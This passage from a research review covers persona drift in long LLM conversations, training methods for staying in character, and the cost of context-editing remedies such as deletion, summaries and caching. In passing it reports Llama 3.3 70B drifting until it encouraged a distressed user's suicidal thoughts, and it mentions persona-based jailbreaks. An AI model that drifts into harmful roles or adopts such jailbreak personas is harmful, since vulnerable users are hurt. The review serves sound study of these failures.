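A model can also score well on consistency because its dialogue is less varied. In open-ended chat, Mistral 7B scored 0.96 on prompt-to-line consistency and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62, a gap Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to Llama's more varied dialogue. Human ratings aren't a firm standard either, since raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The judge agreed with the raters on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, but on only 50% of Q&A verdicts in open-ended chat.

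In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) measure drift without a judge model. They ask a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, then repeat the questions at intervals. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and define drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. This measure counts justified changes as drift too, so an anxious client who feels calmer after good advice would count as having drifted.

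Luo and Laban also reduced drift without any training. A model talking to another model can confuse its own lines with its partner's, so they relabelled every earlier line as the model's own or its partner's. Drift fell in all three models they tested, in conversations of up to 20 lines. The largest reduction was 0.75 standard deviations, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions.

The same confusion probably affects other studies that pair two models. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations, the model playing Deborah from West Virginia repeated, word for word, her partner's line about the parks of Duluth. Some of the drift in such data may therefore come from the format of the history, and better labels might fix it more easily than training.

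### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the user in conversations, as a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy. Training simulated users is useful for testing chatbots, because simulated patients often recover from depression within a few turns.

They first used supervised fine-tuning, then proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Any of the three measures could serve as the reward. They chose prompt-to-line consistency, which they considered the closest to human judgment, and rewarded each line separately, which largely avoids having to spread one reward over a whole conversation.

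They also tested KTO, which learns from stored lines labelled good or bad by the same kind of score. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency.

| Role | Untrained | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

PPO reduced the share of inconsistent lines by 72% for the patient, 95% for the chat partner and 97% for the student. Supervised fine-tuning did just as well for the chat partner but failed to improve the other two roles. This may be because the supervised model learned from all the dialogues that three small models had written, including the inconsistent ones.

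A line can be out of character from the start, so these averages don't measure drift. Over conversations of 10 to 60 lines, only the untrained patient became clearly less consistent, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.57. The student's score hardly changed, and the chat partner's rose from 0.49 to 0.71. After PPO, the patient's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, less than half the original decline. Each figure comes from about ten conversations.

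The gap between PPO and KTO suggests that sampling new lines from the current model matters, but the two algorithms differ in other ways too. It is unclear how much of the conversation history used in training came from the model itself. Abdulhai and colleagues describe generating full dialogues between updates, but they also describe training prompts that contain the conversation so far, taken from a dataset generated by three models. With those prompts, the model would often practise continuing another model's lines.

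### Learning from a fuller description

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses self-distillation instead of a reward. The student gets a summary of about 100 tokens, which might describe Sherlock Holmes as a brilliant, arrogant detective who lives in Baker Street. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, gets a profile of about 2,000 tokens, which would also cover Holmes's way of speaking, his past and his writings on tobacco ash.

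The student talks for 20 turns, or 40 later in training, with another model that mixes ordinary chat with questions about the character. The teacher then corrects the student's replies token by token. The loss gives more weight to reverse KL where the teacher is confident, and more to forward KL where many wordings would be acceptable, because forward KL better preserves variety.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B. All the trained models received only the short summary at test time. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency out of 100.

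| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with consistency rewards | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

The reinforcement learning row shows results for Xu and colleagues' own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' method. With off-policy distillation, the model learned from a separate teacher ten times its size and lost 16.5 points over the same range. Both the teacher and the source of the conversations were different in that case, so we can't tell which one caused the larger fall.

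A cleaner comparison changes only OSPD's training conversations, replacing the student's own with off-policy ones. On CharacterBench, a role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, the average fell from 3.51 to 3.29. On the persona measure of CharacterEval, another role-playing test, it fell from 3.49 to 3.22. Supervised fine-tuning scored 3.00 and 2.90, so on-policy data account for about 43% and 46% of OSPD's gains over it. No other single change in this set of experiments lowered the scores as much, but a separate experiment found a larger drop, to 3.26 on CharacterBench, when the teacher was the current student instead of a slowly updated copy.

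The off-policy comparison gives little evidence about long conversations, since the CharacterEval dialogues had only five turns and Xu and colleagues didn't repeat it at 60 turns. They also don't report how much these results varied between training runs, and they caution against reading much into small differences.

#### Does the student learn to recover?

Xu and colleagues attribute the slower decline to practice in recovering from minor drift. That practice is limited because OSPD's teacher reads the same conversation as the student, including the student's earlier replies, which MAIGO's teacher didn't see. OSPD can therefore teach the student to answer after a bad reply as a better-informed version of itself would, but not to answer as if the bad reply were gone.

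The other limit is that Xu and colleagues filtered the training conversations, using GPT-5.1 to reject about 28% of them for straying too far from the character. They did this because the teacher's predictions may be unreliable after a reply that is badly out of character. The student therefore gets little practice after a complete collapse, where recovery would matter most. Removing the filter lowered the scores slightly.

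Much of the benefit seems to come from learning facts about the character. During most of the training, the student couldn't see the parts of the profile about the character's knowledge, style and history. When Xu and colleagues left the history visible, the trained model contradicted its own backstory in 23% of 60-turn dialogues, compared with 8% under the usual method. A model that runs out of facts about Holmes has to invent some, and in a long conversation its inventions are likely to contradict each other. This is a form of self-conditioned drift, and better knowledge of the character prevents it by reducing the need to invent.

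The benefit carried over to characters from books outside the training data. OSPD scored 3.44 on new characters from familiar genres and 3.32 on those from new genres, ahead of the other methods in both cases. The model may have known something about many of these characters from its original training on books and websites, so the result might not hold for a character a user has just invented.

Supplying the full profile at test time works better still. The untrained model scored 3.81 on CharacterBench with the profile in its prompt, compared with 3.51 for the OSPD model with the summary. A developer who can add 2,000 tokens to the prompt may therefore not need the training, at least in short dialogues. The OSPD model improved to 4.08 with the full profile, but supervised fine-tuning reached 4.23.

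Human raters compared five-turn dialogues and preferred OSPD in 43.2% of cases and the reinforcement learning method in 28.4%, with the rest tied. They did not see 60-turn dialogues, where the gap in consistency scores was widest. Beyond 60 turns, every method deteriorated faster, and the models sometimes contradicted statements from more than 40 turns earlier.

### When the persona belongs to the user

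"Persona drift" can also refer to what a model believes about the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, developed a method called CORE for assistants that remember people's preferences. For each preference, CORE stores a probability for every possible value. After each message, it can commit to an update, defer the decision, or ignore the message. A committed update follows the rule

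new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*g* × Δ)

where Δ is the support the message gives to a value, and *g*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the update.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a user is vegetarian. The user then makes three remarks about how good steak smells, and each adds 1 to the score for eating meat. If the assistant applied every remark at full strength, its confidence would fall to 77% after the first remark and 31% after the third, although the user never mentioned a change of diet. CORE is meant to defer or ignore such remarks but to commit when the user says, "I've started eating meat again."

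Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. They tested it on simulated dialogues that establish a preference before applying pressure, such as appeals to authority or urgency. Their method, CORE, assigned an average of 10.1% of the probability to the wrong values, compared with 12.6% for the best competing method. Removing the step that decides whether to commit, defer or ignore raised the rate of unsupported updates from 11.3% to 22.9%.

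That comparison supports the explicit decision step, but it doesn't show what PPO added or whether training on the model's own replies mattered. The results also concern the model's record of the user, not the model's character or manner.

### The default assistant drifts the other way

A model that forgets an assigned role often falls back on its default style. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work in which models gradually forget a user's constraints and return to that style. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the supervised Holmes, asked about his mornings, said that he gets up early and has breakfast. An assistant with no assigned role drifts the opposite way, losing its default style. Training that helps a model avoid its default style when playing Holmes does not guarantee that it will return to that style when it has no role.

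Lu and colleagues studied this second kind of drift in models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to their usual character. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant character. The main dimensions of character in Gemma 2 27B were nearly the same before and after instruction training. Post-training therefore seems to place the model at one position among characters it had already learned, and a conversation can move it to another. Limiting the model's internal activations prevented the harmful replies in the Llama example, but this did not involve training.

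Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organizations and found that neither the model family nor the amount of reasoning predicted how far a model's style would shift after a long coding session. Compacting the session didn't reliably restore the original style, but inserting a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens once before the next question largely did. This is another case where a small addition to the context did what post-training had not.

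Reinforcement learning may determine where a model drifts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an argument that a model without a human partner settles into the behaviour that training reinforced most. If so, more training of the same kind would make that behaviour more stable, whether or not it suits the conversation.

#### Testing whether a model corrects course

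A developer could take conversations in which an older assistant went wrong and have a new model write the next reply. If the new model behaved normally, that would show it doesn't simply follow the history it reads. Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which every model continued the same recorded session, but that session was ordinary coding work, not a conversation that had gone wrong.

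An improvement between two model versions wouldn't show that on-policy training caused it, because new models usually also differ from old ones in size, data and instructions. The history would also contain another model's replies, and G. and Lindsey found that models process their own text differently. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model with the same reward and number of conversations, one on its own replies and the other on someone else's. Each copy would then continue conversations it had generated, after it had already drifted in them.

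### Could consistency training make a model cling to a bad character?

The answer depends on the standard used in training. The table applies Abdulhai and colleagues' formulas to three invented versions of Ethan's five lines, assuming every line mentions his background and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Ethan's lines | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|
| All five true | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All five keep to the false story | 0 | 1.0 |
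| One false line, then four true ones | 0.8 | 0 |

If line-to-line consistency were the reward, training would favour keeping to the false story over correcting it. Abdulhai and colleagues found a related effect in Llama and Mistral, whose prompt-to-line scores gradually fell as conversations got longer while their line-to-line scores rose, probably because inconsistent lines tend to agree with one another. Using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, as they did, avoids this problem because returning to the description is always rewarded.

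A fixed description creates a different problem, because people sometimes have good reasons to change. Henry, a simulated patient, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admitted he was afraid people would find out he was less put together than he seemed. The judge marked this line as inconsistent, although therapy is meant to help patients open up a little.

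Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalize justified changes. In a separate evaluation, a judge model rated the trained patient's adaptivity at only 40%. They don't report this rating for the untrained model, so the training may not have caused the low score.

A model trained to hold any role it receives might hold a harmful one longer. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of their scale made it more willing to adopt other characters fully. The same scale also affected the success of persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to behave harmfully by giving it a character to play. Abdulhai, Xu and their colleagues measured how well models stay in a role, but not whether they leave it when they should.

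The order of events also seems to matter. CORE made false updates 20.9% of the time when pressure came before the user had stated a preference, and 11.6% of the time when the preference came first. The best competing method made them 31.6% of the time when pressure came first. Once a false entry is stored, CORE's caution about conflicting evidence could protect it as well as a true one. CORE accepted explicit changes of preference at once, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be slow to accept changes that users express weakly.

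OSPD uses the full profile as its standard, but its teacher also reads the student's bad replies and may start to treat them as part of the character. A version for assistants could give the teacher the developer's description of the intended character and hide the earlier replies, as MAIGO does. The student would still read its own drifted conversation, so training would reward it for returning to the description. The training data would need to keep the badly drifted conversations that Xu and colleagues' filter removes, and the tests would need to include cases where the assistant should change.

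## What do the remedies cost, and can they be combined?

Deleting or summarizing old replies saves little money if the provider can reuse text it has already processed. Reasoning before every answer usually costs more than rereading the whole conversation. The bigger drawbacks of context management are lost information and waiting time, while training requires data and computing power up front. Some remedies work better together than alone. Models can also learn to delete parts of their own context, but tests of these models measure how well they handle long texts, not whether they drift.

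### A conversation of 40 turns

Suppose a conversation lasts 40 turns, with 100 tokens in each user message and 500 in each reply. On turn *t*, the model reads *t* user messages and *t* − 1 replies. In total, it reads 820 × 100 + 780 × 500 = 472,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 24,000. If software deletes all earlier replies before each turn, the model reads only the user messages, which total 82,000 tokens.

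If the model sees only the last exchange and the new message, it reads 700 tokens on every turn after the first, or 27,400 in all. Replacing each reply with a 25-token summary adds 19,500 tokens to the 82,000. To write the summaries, a model also has to read 39 replies once more, which adds another 19,500 tokens and brings the input to 121,000. The summaries add 975 tokens of output.

A restart after turn 20, with the user's first 20 messages pasted into the new chat, brings the total to 272,000.

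These savings depend on how long the replies are compared with the user's messages. In the real chats Huang and colleagues studied, the reduced histories that worked about as well as the full one were roughly an eighth as long.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching lets providers store the results of processing a text and reuse them in the next request. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $2.50, and reusing them costs $0.10.

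The table applies these prices to the example. It assumes that the user always answers in time and that the provider can cache text of any length. It leaves out the 20 cents for writing the 40 replies, which is the same in every row.

| What the model reads | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 472,000 | 94.4 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Everything, with a restart after turn 20 | 272,000 | 54.4 cents | 8.7 cents |
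| User messages and one-sentence summaries | 121,000 | 25.2 cents | 7.1 cents |
| User messages only | 82,000 | 16.4 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Last exchange and new message | 27,400 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |

Deleting the replies saves 78 cents without caching but less than 9 cents with it. The summaries cost 7.1 cents, 4.9 of which goes to writing them. They might pay for themselves if they also made the model's answers a quarter shorter, as they did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because that would save about 5 cents on output.

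Keeping only the last exchange (the last row) costs three times as much as keeping only the user's messages, although the model reads a third as many tokens. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the cache matches the start of a request exactly, so a change anywhere in the stored text means processing everything after it again. A fixed rule such as "always omit replies" lets the provider reuse the cache, since each request repeats the previous one and adds a message at the end. With the last exchange only, every request starts with a different message, so the provider can't reuse anything.

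Editing an early turn has the same problem. Suppose that on turn 40, software deletes the second reply. The first 700 tokens still match, but the provider has to reprocess the 21,700 stored tokens that came after the deleted reply. Reading the conversation on that turn costs 5.6 cents instead of 0.4.

The deletion then saves 500 tokens of cached reading per turn. If an edit removes *d* tokens and forces the provider to process *k* tokens again, it pays for itself after

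*k* × (2.50 − 0.10) / (*d* × 0.10) = 24 × *k* / *d* turns.

Deleting the second reply takes more than 1,000 turns to pay for itself. An edit that removes as many tokens as follow it takes 24. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $12.50 per million tokens for storing text and $1 for reusing it, and at those prices the same edit takes 11.5 turns. Deleting a single bad reply rarely saves money, but it may be worth 5 cents if it prevents a wrong answer.

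Large, infrequent cuts are therefore cheaper than small, frequent ones. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives similar advice about clearing old tool outputs and describes a setting for the minimum number of tokens to clear at a time. The clipping method that Wan and colleagues tested on agents also lets the history grow between cuts, whereas a sliding window changes the start of the text at every step. A detector like Huang and colleagues', which decides on every turn whether to keep the old replies, may save tokens without saving much money.

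According to *Context editing*, changing an earlier turn can also invalidate the model's reasoning traces in every later reply. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, Anthropic's interface rejects requests that contain invalidated traces unless the developer has agreed to drop them.

The cache can also expire if the user is slow to reply. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that each use renews the stored text for five minutes at no extra charge, but that the five minutes start when the request begins, so a long reply uses up part of them. If the cache expires before turn 40, reading the history on that turn costs 5.9 cents. Storing the text for an hour instead costs $4 per million tokens, which would raise the total for the full history from 10.4 to 13.9 cents.

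Reasoning is more expensive than any of this. If the model writes a trace of 1,000 tokens before each reply, the 40 traces cost 40 cents, twice as much as the replies. If the traces stay in the history, the model reads another 780,000 tokens, which costs 17 cents with caching and $1.56 without. A long trace may be worth the money on a difficult question, but reasoning on every turn of an easy conversation mostly isn't.

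### Waiting, lost information and training

Summarizing a long history also delays the agent, which usually can't continue until the summary is finished. Cim and colleagues measured this delay with agents that answered a series of questions in one session.

| Model | Summarize at | Summaries | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 16,000 tokens | 15 | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 96,000 tokens | 2 | 8.6% |
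| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,000 tokens | 15 | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96,000 tokens | 2 | 14.5% |

Waiting longer between summaries saves time but makes their content less predictable. When Cim and colleagues summarized the same 4,000-token history ten times, the standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the mean, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens, it was 43% to 172%. To address this, they split the history into blocks and summarize the blocks in parallel. Each request contains the conversation up to its block, so the requests start with the same text and can share a cache.

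This reduces the wait and gives developers more control over how much the summaries contain. It doesn't guarantee that the summaries keep the user's instructions, which ordinary compaction often loses.

A restart requires effort from the user instead. In the example, the user has to copy 20 messages, or about 1,500 words, and check that nothing is missing. Automatic restarts avoid this work by using extra model calls.

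Training requires nothing extra from the user during the conversation, but only someone who can change the model's weights can do it. The published experiments are small. MAIGO, the self-distillation method, hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores on complete problems, and Wan and colleagues' preference training hardly changed exam scores. These results are reassuring about task ability, but a developer would have to repeat such checks for every new model.

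### Do remedies add up?

In the invented example from the first section, halving new errors cut the share of bad turns from 16.7% to 9.1%, and raising recovery to 50% cut it to 3.8%. Doing both gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or 2.0%, the same as removing the link between turns. For example, training a model to wait for missing details could therefore work well with software that repairs bad replies.

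Two remedies that do the same job, such as deleting old replies and training a model to disregard them, should add less.

In the few experiments that combine remedies, the gains partly add up. In Wan and colleagues' agent tests, Qwen3-8B did better with clipping and preference training together than with either one alone. RLSTA, which rewards a good last reply after a flawed history, also worked better when combined with reasoning. Both results concern task scores, and nobody seems to have run a similar comparison for persona drift.

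### A second model that edits the history

Another way to combine remedies is to let a model decide how to edit the history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* does this without any training. Its system, AC3, includes the automatic restart described earlier, in which a second model (the analyzer) checks the assistant's replies against the user's requests. The restart is one of three actions the software can take:

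- **Augment** adds the analysis to the conversation and deletes nothing.
- **Reset** is the restart, which rebuilds the conversation from the user's requirements.
- **Rewrite** has a model write a new version of the conversation.

The table compares these actions with always keeping everything and always deleting all the assistant's turns. The assistant is GPT-5.4, and the scores are out of 100. The first test uses SHARDED problems that were selected for difficulty. In the second, a simulated user starts with a vague request for maths or code and answers follow-up questions. The third uses the customer service tasks for a telephone company.

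| Method | SHARDED problems | Vague requests | Customer service with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60.4 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| Delete the assistant's turns | 74.5 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Augment | 77.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |
| Reset | 77.2 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| Rewrite | 76.6 | 57.5 | 47.4 |

All three actions did slightly better than deletion on the SHARDED problems, but when the assistant had to use tools, none matched the full history, not even Augment, which keeps the whole record. On vague requests, Reset beat the full history by only three problems out of 40 and deletion by one. Reset's customer service score comes from the cautious version, which limits how often it restarts.

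The system also did well on problems not selected for difficulty. On 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% without its replies and 75.7% with Reset. When another model instead faithfully summarized the conversation before each turn, it solved 53.3%, and with two summarizing calls per turn it solved 47.7%, so extra computing doesn't explain Reset's benefit.

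In one version, the researchers removed the instruction to look for errors, and none of 340 summaries mentioned a mistake by the assistant. This comes close to testing whether drift persists after compaction, and it suggests that a faithful summary can preserve the model's mistakes.

#### The editor isn't selective

AC3 can't pick out the harmful parts of a history. The researchers took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations and reran the last turn many times with and without each passage. Most passages made little difference. Sixteen changed accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected from random variation alone. Li and colleagues' experiments with single replies lacked this control for chance, but they also found that some replies matter much more than others.

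Reset kept only 5 of the 66 passages whose removal the researchers could check, and it was no more likely to remove a harmful passage than a useful one. Its benefit comes from rebuilding the request out of the user's messages.

On real conversations from WildChat, a GPT-5-mini judge chose GPT-5.4's answers with Reset over its answers generated without the old replies in context in 88.6% of comparisons. But in a separate check, three other judge models chose the answers generated without the old replies, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

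AC3 needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyzes, which added about 20% to the cost of the customer service tasks. The paper mentions that self-distillation could avoid this by teaching the assistant to do the analysis itself, but nobody has tested that yet.

### A model that edits its own context

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained a model to manage its own context. The paper takes its name from the basin in *Harry Potter* where wizards store their memories. The model, StateLM, has tools that let it:

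- measure the input and check how much space is left
- index a long text, search it and load one passage
- write, update and reread notes
- delete earlier messages from its context

To answer a question about a novel, StateLM searches for a relevant passage, reads it, notes the important facts and deletes the passage. The notes remain available, and a short placeholder marks each deletion. StateLM repeats these steps until it can answer.

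Training had two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.1 answered questions about novels and other long stories using the same tools, producing 3,374 complete runs. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,264 runs that both reached the right answer and deleted text in time, then turned them into 35,737 examples. They dropped some examples of common actions, such as deleting, so the model wouldn't overuse them. They trained the model only on the latest action in each example, since earlier ones might later disappear from the context.

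The second stage was reinforcement learning on the model's own runs. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −0.5, and an unfinished or badly formatted one −1. Every time the model edited its context, the software saved a copy of what the model could see, and training used a sample of these copies.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-14B with two other approaches. MemAgent reads a text in chunks and, by a fixed rule, updates its notes after each one. The larger Qwen3-235B uses StateLM's tools without special training. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

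| Model | Questions about novels | Memory of past chats | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, plain | 77.9 | 54.1 | 5.5 |
| MemAgent, 14B | 78.9 | 59.0 | Not tested |
| StateLM-14B, first stage only | 84.2 | 64.4 | 51.3 |
| StateLM-14B, both stages | 84.9 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-235B with the tools | 80.7 | 67.0 | 55.3 |

StateLM beat MemAgent's fixed rule by about 5 to 6 points when both had a 32,000-token context window. Its large lead over the plain model on research questions is weaker evidence for learned deletion, because those inputs average 552,000 tokens and the plain model can read only 128,000, so the plain model probably never received much of the text it needed.

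Nearly all the improvement came from the first stage, in which the model copied Claude. Reinforcement learning added at most 1.4 points for the 14B model in these tests, but it ran for only 32 steps. In learning to use these tools, the model seems to have gained more from good examples than from practice on its own runs.

The training may also matter mainly for small models. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the same tools and detailed instructions without the training, it answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents correctly, and it often failed because it let its context overflow. The larger Qwen3-235B did well without the training.

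Self-management also has drawbacks. StateLM-14B took about 19 to 23 rounds per problem and deleted messages six to eight times. Because it usually deletes a passage soon after reading it, little text follows the deletion and most of the cache should remain usable. In a test without the search tool, the smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, found a hidden fact in 32,000-token texts 95% of the time, compared with 100% for the plain model, which could read those texts in full.

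These results don't measure drift. StateLM can delete its own messages, but its training rewarded correct answers about long texts, not recognizing when it had misled itself. A model that misreads a passage could write the mistake in its notes and delete the passage that would reveal it. AC3's analyzer did worse at working out what the user wanted when it saw the assistant's replies, and a model that manages its own context always sees them. Researchers could plant a wrong assumption in StateLM's earlier replies and check whether it deletes the assumption or saves it.

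### The remedies side by side

The costs in the table come from the 40-turn example or the experiments above, and the failures include those from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with the requirements restated | All the model's replies | The user's time, or extra model calls | Agents that need a record of their actions; false claims the user repeats |
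| Delete all replies | The model's replies | Nothing extra; cheapest to read with caching | "The second one is not working"; tool use |
| Keep only the last exchange | Everything older | No benefit from caching | Facts and instructions from early messages |
| Delete or correct chosen replies | The replies that seem harmful | Processing all later text again | Finding the harmful reply |
| One-sentence summaries of replies | Most of each reply | One short model call per reply | Requests that need the full reply |
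| Compaction | Most of the history | 9% to 62% of running time in one test | Instructions about how to work; may preserve mistakes |
| Rebuild the request with a second model | Most of the assistant's side | Two or three extra calls per analyzed turn | Tool use |
| Reason before answering | Nothing | Twice the cost of the replies, at 1,000 tokens per trace | Misread requests; questions of taste or values |
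| Reinforcement learning on conversations | Nothing | Training, and often a simulated user | May raise scores without reducing dependence on old replies |
| Self-distillation from a clean history | Nothing; trains the model to rely less on its replies | Training, and possibly less varied answers | Untested when the user refers to an old reply |
| Train the model to manage its context | Whatever the model chooses | A teacher's examples, training and about 20 rounds per problem | Indirect questions that keyword search misses; untested on drift |
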